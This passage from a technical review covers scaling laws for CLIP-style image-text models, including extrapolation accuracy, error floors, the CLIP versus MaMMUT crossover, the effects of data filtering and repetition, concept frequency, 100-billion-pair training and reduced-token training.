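| G/14 | 34 billion | 80.5% | 80.1%, with a different training procedure |
| H/14 | 68 billion | 79.7% | – |
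| g/14 | 68 billion | 80.7% | – |
| G/14 | 68 billion | 81.9% | – |

The g/14 result comes from the model's documentation, reproduced in PaddleNLP's *CLIP-ViT-g-14-laion2B-s34B-b88K*. The training closely matched the forecast's assumptions, with 34.5 billion samples from the same dataset and a batch size of 88,800. The miss of 0.7 points is large relative to the predicted improvement over H/14, which was only 1.1 points. The actual improvement was 0.4 points, so a prediction of no improvement would have been more accurate.

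This is weak evidence against the law, because the g/14 run used only about 1.5 times the compute of H/14 and identical runs can differ by 0.4 points. The forecast was also for a "well-tuned" model. The g/14 run used twice the learning rate of H/14, which may not have been the best choice.

The result for the larger model, bigG/14, needs more interpretation. *REACHING 80% ZERO-SHOT ACCURACY WITH OPENCLIP* (Wortsman, 2023) describes how the team trained it. To save compute, they hid half the patches of every picture during the main phase, which covered 32 billion samples in batches of 160,000. The model then scored 79.07%, about 1.4 points below the forecast of 80.5%. The team next ran three short rounds of further training, each starting from that model and using whole pictures. The three resulting models scored between 79.2% and 79.45%, and averaging their parameters produced the final score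 of 80.1%.

Hiding half the patches roughly halves the image encoder's compute, so the main phase used about as much compute as g/14's full run. The law predicts about 79% for that much compute, almost exactly what bigG/14 scored. The three extra rounds add some 7 billion samples at full compute per sample, which raises the prediction to about 79.7%, slightly below the final result. The law therefore predicted the results well for the compute the team actually used, but part of the final score came from averaging, which takes almost no compute and which the fitted models had not used. On MS-COCO retrieval, bigG/14 scored 74.9%, compared with a forecast of 75.7% for a full run.

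Both tests used at most about twice the compute of the largest model in the fit, so they provide little evidence of how well the law holds at higher compute. Nobody seems to have published results for the three models at 68 billion samples, where each model would have seen every image-text pair about 29 times.

The main reason to distrust longer extrapolations is that the fitted law has no error floor. It has the error falling towards zero, although some ImageNet pictures have wrong or ambiguous labels that no model could match consistently. According to the law, a CLIP model would reach 90% accuracy with somewhat over 1,000 times the compute of the H/14 run. If a tenth of the answers were unattainable for a model of this kind, no amount of compute would get it past 90%. The floor cannot be located from the data. Error fell with an exponent of 0.13 between the lowest-compute B/32 run and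 L/14 with the same number of samples, and with an exponent of about 0.10 between that L/14 run and H/14. A floor would produce this kind of slowdown, but so would noise or a poor choice of models at the high-compute end.

A better recipe or different data can also matter more than scale. Google's BASIC had already reached 85.7% on ImageNet without being trained on ImageNet's pictures, several points above the highest forecast in the table. It used a private collection of labelled pictures, and Cherti and colleagues note that researchers had matched 973 of ImageNet's thousand categories to labels in that collection.

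### Tasks on which scale helps little

Cherti and colleagues tested the models on 35 classification tasks. As in OpenAI's original work, the averages follow a smooth trend, but results differ widely between tasks. H/14 used 26 times as much compute as B/32, and its average accuracy was 56.4%, compared with 50.7% for B/32. Both models were trained on 34 billion samples from the largest dataset.

| Task | B/32 | H/14 |
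|---|---|---|
| Type of land in satellite pictures | 46.9% | 71.7% |
| Aircraft model | 24.1% | 42.8% |
| Handwritten digits | 67.7% | 72.9% |
| Tumour tissue (two answers) | 59.4% | 53.6% |
| Orientation of a simple shape (40 answers) | 3.8% | 2.6% |
| Distance to the nearest vehicle (four answers) | 27.1% | 11.1% |

Even accuracy on handwritten digits did not improve steadily, since L/14 scored only 54.9%. On the last three tasks, H/14 did about as well as guessing or worse. A power law for ImageNet errors does not describe such tasks, and a law fitted to the average would combine tasks that improve with tasks that don't.

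*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) looked for the same problem in visual reasoning, using 32 OpenCLIP models that span the same datasets and training lengths. More compute did not reduce errors on questions about spatial relations or time. It reduced counting errors, but so slowly that matching people would take several orders of magnitude more compute. The error rate on negation, such as judging whether a caption correctly states that something is absent, stayed at about 87%. The study connects these failures to reporting bias, people's habit of leaving out of captions what seems too obvious to mention. For example, few people caption a photo of a dog on a sofa by saying that there is no cat in it, so collecting more captions of the same kind adds few examples of what people leave out.

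## The 2025 comparison of CLIP with a model that also writes captions

Cherti and colleagues fitted their 2022 law to a handful of models, most of which were trained on every image-caption pair many times. In June 2025, Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues, a group that included Cherti, published *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*. They trained models at many more combinations of size and training length, repeated the data very little, and used the resulting curves to compare training methods. Their main comparison is between CLIP and MaMMUT, which learns both to match captions with pictures and to write captions.

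### How MaMMUT works

*MaMMUT* (Kuo, Piergiovanni and colleagues at Google, 2023) combined the two kinds of training in a single model. The model has an image encoder like CLIP's and one text network, which processes each caption twice.

In one pass, the text network cannot see the picture. Every word can draw on every other word, and the network averages its outputs into one vector for the whole caption. The contrastive loss then compares this vector with the image vectors, as in CLIP. In the other pass, the same network with the same parameters predicts the caption token by token. Each word can now draw only on earlier words, but extra layers give the network access to the picture. The captioning loss is the usual autoregressive loss, and training minimises a weighted sum:

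L = L(contrastive) + λ × L(captioning)

The original team and Nezhurina et al. both weighted the two losses equally (λ = 1). The image encoder accounts for most of the computation and runs only once per image, so the captioning loss added only about 16% to the computation needed to train Google's large model.

In small-scale tests, Kuo and colleagues found that adding the captioning loss to a contrastive model raised its accuracy at answering questions about pictures from 63.5% to 71.7%. Retrieval hardly changed. On MS-COCO, the model ranked the right picture first for 38.7% of captions, up from 38.2%, and the right caption first for 54.3% of pictures, down from 54.8%. The two losses compete to some extent, since picture retrieval fell from 40.8% to 37.3% when the team shifted most of the weight from the contrastive loss to the captioning loss. All these tests used models of one size, so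 they could not show whether the balance changes with scale.

### Design

Nezhurina and colleagues combined five sizes of image encoder with three patch sizes, which gave 15 configurations of each method. The CLIP models had between 62 million and 989 million parameters. They used 11 training lengths, from 1.28 million to 3.07 billion samples seen. The training data came from three open datasets, DataComp, Re-LAION and DFN, each with about 1.4 billion image-text pairs. On DFN, they trained only up to about 300 million samples. The longest runs went through a dataset just over twice.

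For every run, the team tried several batch sizes, learning rates and warmup lengths. This matters most for short runs. The best CLIP runs on 1.28 million samples used batches of 512, which allowed 2,500 updates. The batches of about 91,000 that suited the longest runs would have allowed only 14. But tuning can also add noise. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of methods for fitting scaling laws, found that fits were less stable when researchers searched for the best learning rate than when they fixed it. This may be because the values tried miss the true optimum by a different amount for each model.

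The team measured compute in GFLOPs (billions of operations), multiplying the operations in a forward pass on one image-text pair by the number of samples seen. The usual count of training FLOPs includes the backward pass and is about three times higher. As in the 2022 study, the team fitted its scaling laws to only the best run in each interval of compute. On DataComp, this left 25 CLIP runs and 27 MaMMUT runs.

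### A formula with a chance level and a floor

The 2022 law was a plain power law. Nezhurina and colleagues added two constants:

error = A × (C + B)^(−α) + E

A model that guesses among ImageNet's thousand categories is wrong 99.9% of the time, and no untrained model should do much worse. B keeps the predicted error near this level when compute, C, is tiny, and has little effect once C is much larger. Without B, the predicted error would grow without limit as compute approached zero. E is the error that more compute would not remove with this kind of training, including error caused by wrong labels.

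For CLIP trained on DataComp and tested on ImageNet, the fitted constants are A = 57.862, α = 0.227 and E = 0.111, with C in GFLOPs. An L/14 model trained on 12.8 billion samples uses about 2.14 × 10¹² GFLOPs, so

error = 57.862 × (2.14 × 10¹²)^(−0.227) + 0.111 = 0.092 + 0.111 = 0.203

That is an accuracy of 79.7%. Nezhurina and colleagues give 79.6%, and the difference comes from rounding in the published constants.

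The published value of B is 18.391, which is almost certainly a natural logarithm. If B were 18.391 GFLOPs, the formula would give an untrained model an error of about 3,000%. If B is e^18.391, or about 97 million GFLOPs, that error is 100%, as it should be. The other ImageNet and retrieval fits also give sensible values when read this way. B is then about 14 times the compute of the smallest CLIP run, but less than a ten-thousandth of the compute in the example above.

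The new exponent of 0.227 is about twice the 0.11 that Cherti and colleagues reported, but the two results are compatible. Near 10¹² GFLOPs, the floor makes up half of the fitted error. Only the other half shrinks as compute grows, so the total error falls with a local exponent of about 0.11. The match is partly luck, because the training data differed.

### Where the two curves cross

CLIP does better with little compute and MaMMUT does better with a lot. These ImageNet accuracies follow from the published constants for DataComp:

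| Compute (GFLOPs) | CLIP | MaMMUT |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | 57.9% | 55.2% |
| 10¹¹ | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| 2.14 × 10¹² | 79.7% | 81.7% |

Nezhurina and colleagues found that MaMMUT overtook CLIP between about 10¹⁰ and 10¹¹ GFLOPs on all three datasets, for both ImageNet classification and MS-COCO retrieval. When they fine-tuned the DataComp models to label every pixel of a picture by category, MaMMUT moved ahead with much less compute, at about 10⁹ GFLOPs. This consistency is good evidence that the crossover is real, though all the results come from one team's code and training procedure.

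The crossover is at a small scale by current standards. A CLIP L/14 reaches 10¹¹ GFLOPs after about 600 million samples, less than a twentieth of the number OpenAI used to train its own L/14. A developer training a model for practical use would normally train well past the crossover, but someone comparing the two methods in a small pilot experiment would pick CLIP.

CLIP's early lead could simply reflect the extra compute that captioning requires. MaMMUT needs 2.5 times as much compute per pair as CLIP for the smallest model, S/32, but only 20% more for L/14. The MaMMUT models that did best near 10¹⁰ GFLOPs need about 64% more compute per pair than CLIP models of the same size. If MaMMUT had 64% more compute at that point, its formula would give 59.2%, above CLIP's 57.9%.

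Nezhurina and colleagues point out that comparing exponents reveals little about which method is better. On ImageNet the exponents are nearly equal, at 0.227 for CLIP and 0.233 for MaMMUT, so the team compared the slopes of the fitted curves. At 5 × 10¹⁰ GFLOPs, each extra unit of compute reduces MaMMUT's error by 19% more than CLIP's, and at 5 × 10¹¹ by 12% more. MaMMUT's predicted lead at larger scales comes from its lower error floor, 7.6% against 11.1%. At 2.14 × 10¹² GFLOPs, MaMMUT's error is still further above its floor than CLIP's is, by 10.7 percentage points against 9.2.

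Nezhurina and colleagues compared the datasets in the same way and found that DFN gave the lowest errors for both methods on both tasks. They also confirmed the 2022 finding that OpenAI's private data favour classification and LAION's favour retrieval, this time without heavy repetition.

### SigLIP, CoCa and a pure captioner

The team also trained three other kinds of model on DataComp and compared their ImageNet errors.

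SigLIP, which replaces CLIP's loss with the sigmoid loss, improved with compute at about the same rate as CLIP or slightly more slowly. Google's released SigLIP models outperform the original CLIP, but Google also trained them on far more data. The L/16 version scores 80.4% on ImageNet after training on 40 billion samples from a private collection of 10 billion pairs. The controlled comparison suggests that the data and longer training account for most of the released models' advantage. This fits Zhai and colleagues' earlier finding that the sigmoid loss's advantage shrinks as batches grow.

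CoCa combines contrastive and captioning losses, as MaMMUT does, but splits the text network into one part that processes only the caption and another that combines it with the picture. MaMMUT outperformed CoCa at equal compute. CoCa's curve may eventually cross CLIP's, but the team had too few small-scale measurements of CoCa to tell.

Cap, which is trained only to write captions, did worse than both CLIP and MaMMUT. Nezhurina and colleagues take this as evidence that the contrastive loss is important for zero-shot classification. The comparison is partly unfair because Cap has to be scored differently. It cannot compare a picture's vector with a category's vector, so it calculates how probable each category's description is as a caption for the picture and chooses the most probable one. MaMMUT can use either method, and it gets much better results by comparing vectors. Some of Cap's deficit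 therefore comes from the scoring method, so the result does not show that an image encoder learns less about pictures from captioning.

### Predicting larger models

To test the formula, the team fitted it only to runs below a compute limit and used it to predict the accuracy of larger runs. They did the same with a version of the formula without a floor. These are the results for a limit of 5 × 10¹¹ GFLOPs. All four models processed 3.07 billion training samples.

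| Model | Measured | Predicted with a floor | Predicted without a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP L/14 | 76.6% | 75.9% | 77.7% |
| CLIP H/14 | 78.4% | 77.9% | 80.5% |
| MaMMUT L/14 | 78.4% | 77.7% | 79.4% |
| MaMMUT H/14 | 79.4% | 80.1% | 82.4% |

Every prediction that included an error floor was within 0.7 points of the measured result. All four predictions without a floor were too optimistic, and their errors grew with model size, reaching 2.1 points for CLIP's H/14 and 3.0 for MaMMUT's. This is direct evidence that ImageNet error does not follow a straight line on logarithmic axes; the 2022 data gave only weak evidence of this. But H/14 used less than three times the compute limit, so the test provides little evidence about long extrapolations.

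The stated uncertainty was also too small. In a harder test, the team fitted the formula only to runs below 2.5 × 10¹¹ GFLOPs. Four of the six larger models then fell outside the 95% confidence intervals, all of them more accurate than predicted. The intervals account for uncertainty in the formula's four constants but not for the possibility that the formula itself is wrong.

The longest extrapolation was to L/14 models trained on 12.8 billion samples, which took about four times the compute of the largest run in the fit.

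| Model | Predicted | 95% interval | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP L/14 | 79.6% | 78.8–80.4% | 79.2% |
| MaMMUT L/14 | 82.0% | 81.5–82.6% | 80.3% |

The CLIP prediction was good, but DataComp had already reported the result in 2023. Nezhurina and colleagues trained the MaMMUT model themselves, and it scored 1.7 points below their prediction. It beat the CLIP model by 1.1 points instead of the predicted 2.4, while using 20% more compute.

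They attribute the shortfall to repetition. Training on 12.8 billion samples meant going through DataComp about nine times, while the formula came from runs with at most 2.2 passes. A model does learn less from repeated pairs than from new ones, so repetition probably explains part of the shortfall. It may not explain all of it, because the CLIP model also went through the data nine times and fell only 0.4 points short. Repetition would have to hurt MaMMUT much more than CLIP, perhaps because predicting every word makes it easier to memorise captions, and the study did not test this.

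The other reason is that the team's own fits disagree. They fitted one formula relating error to compute and another of the same kind relating error to the number of samples seen. For the MaMMUT model's compute budget, the second fit predicts 79.9%, with an interval of 79.5% to 80.4%. The measured 80.3% lies inside that interval, although the second fit makes no allowance for repetition either. The choice of fit alone changes the prediction for MaMMUT by about two points, and the two intervals do not overlap. Training on a dataset with 12.8 billion different pairs would show how much of the miss is due to repetition.

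### How the floor and exponent depend on the learning rate

Nezhurina and colleagues repeated the DataComp analysis with a simpler training schedule. In the main experiments, the learning rate fell along a cosine curve to the end of each run, so every training length needed a separate run. With a constant learning rate, one run provides measurements at every length. The team reports that this reduced compute by 98%, though the GPU hours they list for DataComp fell by 64%.

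The constant schedule gave the same crossover, between 10¹⁰ and 10¹¹ GFLOPs. But the fitted constants changed a great deal:

| Fit | Exponent, cosine | Exponent, constant | Floor, cosine | Floor, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ImageNet | 0.227 | 0.168 | 11.1% | 12.1% |
| MaMMUT, ImageNet | 0.233 | 0.379 | 7.6% | 19.8% |
| CLIP, retrieval | 0.230 | 0.123 | 21.6% | 8.9% |
| MaMMUT, retrieval | 0.263 | 0.335 | 21.2% | 24.9% |

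On ImageNet, MaMMUT's error floor is lower than CLIP's with the cosine schedule but higher with the constant schedule. The constant-schedule fits therefore imply that CLIP would overtake MaMMUT again at about 10¹³ GFLOPs, roughly ten times the largest compute measured. A floor of 19.8% would also cap MaMMUT's accuracy at 80.2%, but the team's own L/14 model, trained with a decaying learning rate, slightly exceeded that. The floors depend too heavily on the schedule to be limits of the task or of the method.

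Some of the change could be a real effect of the learning rate. *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification* (2026) analyses a simplified classifier whose error falls with an exponent of 1/3 when the learning rate is constant and one closer to 1/2 when it decays. CLIP's exponents are also higher when the rate decays, but MaMMUT's are lower, so this mechanism cannot explain both.

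A more likely cause is that the data do not determine the floor and the exponent separately. Over a limited range, a curve that falls quickly toward a high floor looks much like one that falls slowly toward a low floor. This would make the exponent and the floor move in the same direction, as they do in three of the four rows above. Scaling-law fits for language models have the same problem. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), the exponent fitted to a single set of results ranged from 0.048 to 0.074, depending on how high a floor the fit allowed.

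Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how much this ambiguity affects forecasts. For each of four published sets of scaling data, they searched for formulas that fitted at least as well as the one found by the standard method, then extrapolated to 300 times the largest compute in the data. Depending on the set, the most optimistic and most pessimistic formulas differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss. Part of this spread arose because the standard method had not found the best fit. In an artificial example, however, two formulas within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75.

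Even a well-determined floor would not identify which errors are permanent. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) fitted floors to the average error of models that answer questions about pictures, then checked the individual questions. About a third were never answered correctly at any model size or level of image detail tested. Even on a task with a fitted floor close to zero, the largest model could still get some questions wrong when given the most image detail.

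## The effect of more, better and repeated image-text pairs

Developers can train a contrastive model on new image-text pairs, repeat old ones, select pairs that show rarer things, or improve the captions. Which helps most depends on how much data they already have and what they want the model to recognise. With a very large dataset, the first ten or so passes help nearly as much as new pairs would. Beyond about 10 billion pairs, new ones barely improve scores on standard benchmarks and mainly help with rarer languages and places. Showing the model its rare pairs more often also helps. The evidence on better captions is weaker because the main results combine them with other changes.

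### Strict filtering and repeated pairs

DataComp is a benchmark for choosing training data. Participants select a subset of a pool of image-text pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They then train a CLIP model on the subset for a fixed number of samples and test the model on 38 datasets. (The DataComp dataset of 1.4 billion pairs in the 2025 comparison is a selection from the benchmark's largest pool.) Fixing the length of training makes entries comparable, but it doesn't show how the best subset changes with training length.

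In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained small CLIP models on DataComp's pool of 128 million pairs and on filtered subsets of it, for between 32 and 640 million samples. To imitate LAION's filter, they made one subset of only the pairs with a similarity score above 0.28, about 10% of the pool. After 128 million samples, models trained on this subset were on average 7.5 points more accurate across 18 tasks than models trained on the unfiltered pool. After about 450 million samples, the models trained on the unfiltered pool were more accurate. By then, models trained on the subset had seen each pair about 35 times, compared with fewer than four times for those trained on the full pool.

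To explain this reversal, the team started from an ordinary scaling law, error = a·n^b + d, where n is the number of samples seen, d is the floor and b is negative. They assumed that b weakens each time the model goes through the same pairs. On pass k it is

b_k = b × (1/2)^((k−1)/τ)

where τ is a half-life, measured in passes. The error after k passes is

error = a·n₁^b₁ × (n₂/n₁)^b₂ × … × (n_k/n_(k−1))^b_k + d

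where n_j is the number of samples seen by the end of pass j.

They ranked the pool with T-MARS, which hides any writing in a picture before scoring how well the caption fits. Many web pictures match their captions only because the caption's words appear in the picture. They divided the top 40% into four groups of 12.8 million pairs each, trained models on each group separately for up to ten passes, and fitted the formula to the models' ImageNet errors.

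| Group by T-MARS score | b on the first pass | Half-life τ, in passes |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | −0.18 | 4.36 |
| 10–20% | −0.15 | 4.27 |
| 20–30% | −0.12 | 3.00 |
| 30–40% | −0.10 | 1.55 |

By the fifth pass, the exponent for the top group has weakened to −0.18 × 0.5^(4/4.36), or −0.095. A first pass through the lowest group, at −0.10, is then slightly more useful than another pass through the top group.

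For a mixture of groups, the formula averages their exponents and multiplies each half-life by the number of groups. The multiplication is specific to contrastive training, where a dataset of N pairs offers about N² comparisons between pictures and captions. Doubling the dataset quadruples the comparisons but only doubles the length of a pass, so each pass uses up a smaller share of what the model could learn. The team also tried letting the half-life grow as other powers of the number of groups, but proportional growth fitted best.

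The team's published code for *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* supplies the remaining constants. The error after the first pass is (0.022 × n/100,000)^b + 0.1, which for the top group is (0.022 × 128)^(−0.18) + 0.1, or 93%. The second pass doubles n and multiplies the error by 2^(−0.154), or 0.90. The third multiplies it by 1.5^(−0.131), or 0.95, and the later factors soon approach 1. Doing the same for a mixture of the top three groups gives these predicted errors:

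| Samples seen | Top 10% of pairs | Top 30% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 32 million | 81% | 85% |
| 640 million | 71% | 60% |

With 32 million samples, the model goes through the top 10% two and a half times and does not finish a single pass through the top 30%, so the better pairs win. With 640 million, it makes 50 passes through the smaller set, and the last 40 of them lower the predicted error by only about one point. (The code applies the later factors to the floor as well, which the printed formula does not. The printed formula gives 73% and 63% in the bottom row, so the ranking is the same.)

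In actual training, the top 10% also did best at 32 million samples and the top 30% at 640 million. This is good evidence for the formula, because the team had fitted it only to the separate groups, not to mixtures of them.

The evidence comes from small models and a small pool, all with a batch size of 4,096. Goyal and colleagues warn that with a pool a hundred times larger, the constants may not hold and the reversal could come much later. They report that their formula closely matches the errors of the B/32 and B/16 models from the 2022 open study, but the comparison does not include the larger L/14.

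The 2022 results allow a rough check of the half-life rule. A mixed sample of 12.8 million pairs had a half-life of about three passes, which would become about 97 passes for a dataset of 400 million. By this rule, extending training from 13 to 34 billion samples should help about two thirds as much with 400 million pairs as with 2.3 billion. B/16 gained 2.0 points with the smaller dataset and 2.1 with the larger, while L/14 gained 0.8 and 2.1. The rule predicts roughly the right size of effect, but it seems to underestimate how much repetition hurts large models.

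### How often a concept appears

A dataset of billions of image-text pairs can still contain only a few hundred examples of some concepts. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied how a model's accuracy on a concept depends on how often the concept appears in its training data.

They collected 4,029 concepts from 27 tests: the category names from classification tests and the nouns from captions and image-generation prompts. They counted each concept in three steps:

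1. They reduced the words of every training caption to their dictionary forms and built an index showing which captions contain each word. A concept of several words counts only if the caption contains all of them.
2. They ran an image-tagging model, RAM++, over the pictures to find which concepts each one shows.
3. They counted the pairs in which both the caption and the picture contain the concept.

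The study covered ten CLIP models trained on four datasets of 3 to 400 million pairs, and 24 image generators, most of them diffusion models. In every case, performance rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of frequency:

accuracy ≈ c + m × log₁₀(frequency)

If a model recognises 30% of pictures of things it saw a thousand times and 40% of pictures of things it saw ten thousand times, then by this rule it needs a hundred thousand appearances to reach 50% and a million to reach 60%. The title calls this "exponential data" because each equal step in accuracy requires multiplying the number of examples by the same factor. The straight line cannot continue indefinitely, since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and some of the plots show a slight dip for the most common concepts.

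Common concepts might score well only because the training data contain near-copies of the test pictures. To check, the team removed the 50 million pairs most similar to the test sets from a dataset of 200 million, then analysed a model trained on the rest. Accuracy fell substantially, but the log-linear relation remained. The relation also appeared in models trained on 30 million artificial pairs, whose mix of concepts is quite different from the web's.

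These controls make near-duplicates an unlikely explanation, but they do not show that adding examples of a concept would improve performance on it as the trend predicts. The study compares different concepts within one model, and rare concepts may also be harder. For example, a wormsnake, which is a rare concept, is harder to tell from its relatives than a dog is from a car. The plots also average over many concepts of similar frequency, so they are weak evidence about any single concept. For image generators, the trend was less consistent when people scored the images. The log-linear relation reappeared in a follow-up in which six participants judged whether Stable Diffusion had drawn 360 public figures correctly.

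More than two thirds of the concepts were very rare in every dataset. Concept frequencies were strongly correlated across the four CLIP datasets (0.63 to 0.97), even though the datasets were collected and filtered differently. Another web crawl of the same kind would therefore probably contain few examples of the same concepts. The researchers built a test called Let It Wag! from about 130,000 images of 290 of the rarest concepts. The 40 CLIP models tested scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, though the gap was smaller for the most capable models.

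Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing cause and effect in *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training*. They grouped DataComp's images by similarity into about 50,000 clusters, some with fewer than a thousand images and others with more than a million. Their method, DynamiCS, samples from each cluster in proportion to its size raised to the power α. Setting α to 1 gives ordinary random sampling, and setting it to 0 makes every cluster contribute equally. They chose α = 0.2, so a cluster a thousand times larger than another supplies only about four times as many samples.

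Four B/16 models trained on the same number of samples from a filtered set of about 130 million pairs. Each pass used a selection half the size of the dataset. This selection stayed the same on every pass for two of the models and changed each time for the other two.

| Sampling | ImageNet | Let It Wag! |
|---|---|---|
| Random, same selection every pass | 64.5% | 35.5% |
| Random, new selection every pass | 66.2% | 36.2% |
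| By cluster, same selection every pass | 68.0% | 43.7% |
| By cluster, new selection every pass | 69.2% | 46.5% |

Sampling by cluster added 10.3 points on the rare concepts and 3.0 on ImageNet, without new pairs or extra training. How often rare material appears in training therefore affects how well a model learns it. The clusters are groups of similar pictures rather than the concepts that Udandarao and colleagues counted, so the experiment does not test the log-linear formula. The table also shows a smaller benefit from variety. Drawing a new selection for each pass added 1.7 points on ImageNet with random sampling and 1.2 with cluster sampling.

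In shorter runs, moderate balancing of concepts (α = 0.2) scored 39.2% on ImageNet, compared with 38.5% for perfect balance (α = 0) and 33.8% for random sampling. Liang and colleagues also cite work that found CLIP fairly robust to unbalanced data, which fits this result.

### From 10 billion to 100 billion pairs

Resampling only repeats pairs already in a dataset. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested the effect of adding new pairs at the largest scale reported so far. They collected 100 billion pairs from the web, ten times as many as in any earlier dataset they knew of. They removed harmful images and personal information but did not filter for quality or language, and drew random subsets of 1 and 10 billion pairs.

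They trained SigLIP models of three sizes on each set, always for 100 billion samples. A model thus went through the smallest set 100 times, the middle one ten times and the full set once. Because compute was the same, the comparison shows directly what new pairs are worth relative to repeated ones. These are the error rates of the largest model, H/14, in percent:

| Test | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
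|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, zero-shot | 29.6 | 25.6 | 24.9 |
| MS-COCO, finding the picture for a caption | 64.9 | 60.3 | 59.3 |
| MS-COCO, finding the caption for a picture | 48.6 | 42.0 | 42.5 |
| Dollar Street, where the picture comes from | 64.6 | 59.1 | 53.7 |
| GeoDE, which country the picture comes from | 56.9 | 50.2 | 47.6 |
| Dollar Street, naming the object | 50.0 | 48.6 | 47.4 |
| GeoDE, naming the object | 6.0 | 4.9 | 4.8 |

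Increasing the training data from 1 to 10 billion image-text pairs clearly improved results on the standard benchmarks, but increasing it from 10 to 100 billion made no statistically significant difference (p = 0.9). The second increase did improve results (p = 0.002) on tests of cultural diversity such as Dollar Street and GeoDE, which contain pictures of everyday objects from many countries.

Most of the cultural gain from the larger dataset came from identifying where a picture was taken, rather than from recognising household objects from poorer or less photographed countries. With ten labelled examples of each place, the model's error in identifying locations fell by 5.4 points on Dollar Street and 2.6 on GeoDE. Its error in naming objects fell by only 1.2 and 0.1 points respectively.

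In tests with captions in 36 languages, adding data also improved retrieval more for languages with little presence on the web than for common ones, and this difference was greater for larger models. Telugu, for example, makes up 0.036% of the dataset, so a random billion pairs contain about 360,000 in Telugu, while the full dataset contains about 36 million.

Changing the data mix helped with rare languages, as it had with rare concepts. Seven rare languages together made up 0.8% of the data. Raising each to 1% considerably improved retrieval in those languages and slightly worsened it in the common ones.

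Filtering for quality can reduce this kind of diversity. Wang and colleagues used a CLIP model to select 5 billion well-matched English pairs. Models trained on these pairs did better on standard benchmarks than models trained on a random English sample of the same size, but worse on other tests, especially those of cultural diversity. A filter trained on mostly Western data may reject good pairs from elsewhere. A second filter, trained on the team's own multilingual data, also reduced diversity, so the problem is not limited to OpenAI's CLIP.

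The extra data also made little difference when the team connected their L/16 image encoders to PaliGemma, a language model that answers questions about pictures. The average score was 73.6 with the encoder trained on 1 billion pairs and 73.9 with the one trained on 100 billion. With PaliGemma's other training setting, the scores were 75.1 and 75.3. The encoders trained on 10 billion pairs scored lowest both times, which suggests that noise exceeds any effect of dataset size.

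Wang and colleagues also fitted an error floor for each dataset. For ImageNet, the floor fell from 26.7% with 1 billion pairs to 24.5% with 10 billion and 23.3% with 100 billion. This decline is plausible, since more varied data should raise the best accuracy that unlimited training could reach. The exact values are less certain because the fitted exponents vary between 0.36, 0.64 and 0.52, which may reflect the same trade-off between floor and exponent as in the 2025 comparison.

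### Fewer tokens per pair

The studies above count data in pairs, but training can also use less compute per pair. An image encoder with 16-pixel patches normally divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 tokens. Shrinking the image to 112 by 112 pixels reduces this to 49. *An Inverse Scaling Law for CLIP Training* (Li, Wang and Xie, 2023) measured how much accuracy models of different sizes lose from this reduction.

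They trained three CLIP models on LAION's 400 million pairs, going through them 6.4 times with shortened inputs. A brief final phase with full-sized pictures followed. Cutting the image tokens from 196 to 16 by shrinking the pictures lowered ImageNet accuracy by these amounts:

| Model | Parameters in the image encoder | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| S/16 | 22 million | 6.2 |
| B/16 | 87 million | 4.3 |
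| L/16 | 304 million | 3.0 |

Larger models lose less accuracy when trained on shorter inputs. To stay within about one point of full accuracy, S/16 needed 101 image tokens and 16 text tokens, while L/16 needed only 50 and 6. Li and colleagues call this an "inverse scaling law". The name is confusing because "inverse scaling" usually refers to tasks on which larger models do worse. Here larger models remain more accurate, and the number of tokens they need falls with size. The "law" is a trend across three model sizes, without a fitted formula.

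Shrinking the whole picture worked better than dropping random patches as a way to shorten the input. With three quarters of the image tokens removed, L/16 scored 68.9% with shrinking and 67.6% with dropped patches. Shrinking keeps the overall content of the picture, which a contrastive model needs to tell it apart from others.

Training with 112 by 112 pixel images ran about four times faster and lowered L/16's accuracy by only 0.3 points. With the team's training method, CLIPA, an L/16 reached 67.8% accuracy in about three days on eight A100 GPUs, or roughly 580 GPU-hours, while OpenCLIP's B/16 had needed about 10,700 GPU-hours to reach 67.1%. The much larger G/14 reached 83.0% with CLIPA and trained about 33 times faster than OpenCLIP's version.

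Shorter inputs probably do not explain all of the first of these savings. The main CLIPA experiments used about 2.6 billion samples, a fifth of the 13 billion used for OpenCLIP's B/16, and the models being compared differ in size. Still, the method has become common in low-cost training. DynamiCS also uses small images for most of its training, and its creators report that it costs about 3% as much as OpenCLIP.

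Retrieval is an exception to the trend. When captions had eight tokens or fewer, larger models lost about as much retrieval accuracy as smaller ones. Captions cut this short no longer contain the details that distinguish similar images, and a larger encoder cannot recover them.

### Better captions

Shortening captions sometimes improved accuracy slightly. Li and colleagues found this for B/16 and L/16 on ImageNet when they cut captions from 32 tokens to 16 or 8, giving priority to nouns, then adjectives, then other words. Many of the removed words were probably noise. Mismatched pairs are a more serious problem. Udandarao and colleagues found that the picture and caption shared none of the identified concepts in 5% of LAION-400M's pairs and 36% of those in YFCC-15M, a collection of Flickr photographs. Such pairs make a dataset larger, but a contrastive model learns little or nothing useful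 from them.

Developers can have another model rewrite poor captions instead of discarding them. In *Let ViT Speak*, Fang, Lan and colleagues (2026) trained an image encoder called GenLIP on Recap-DataComp-1B, a version of DataComp with about a billion rewritten captions. GenLIP is a single transformer that takes in the patches of a picture and predicts the caption token by token, with no contrastive objective. Developers then use it as the image encoder of a multimodal language model.

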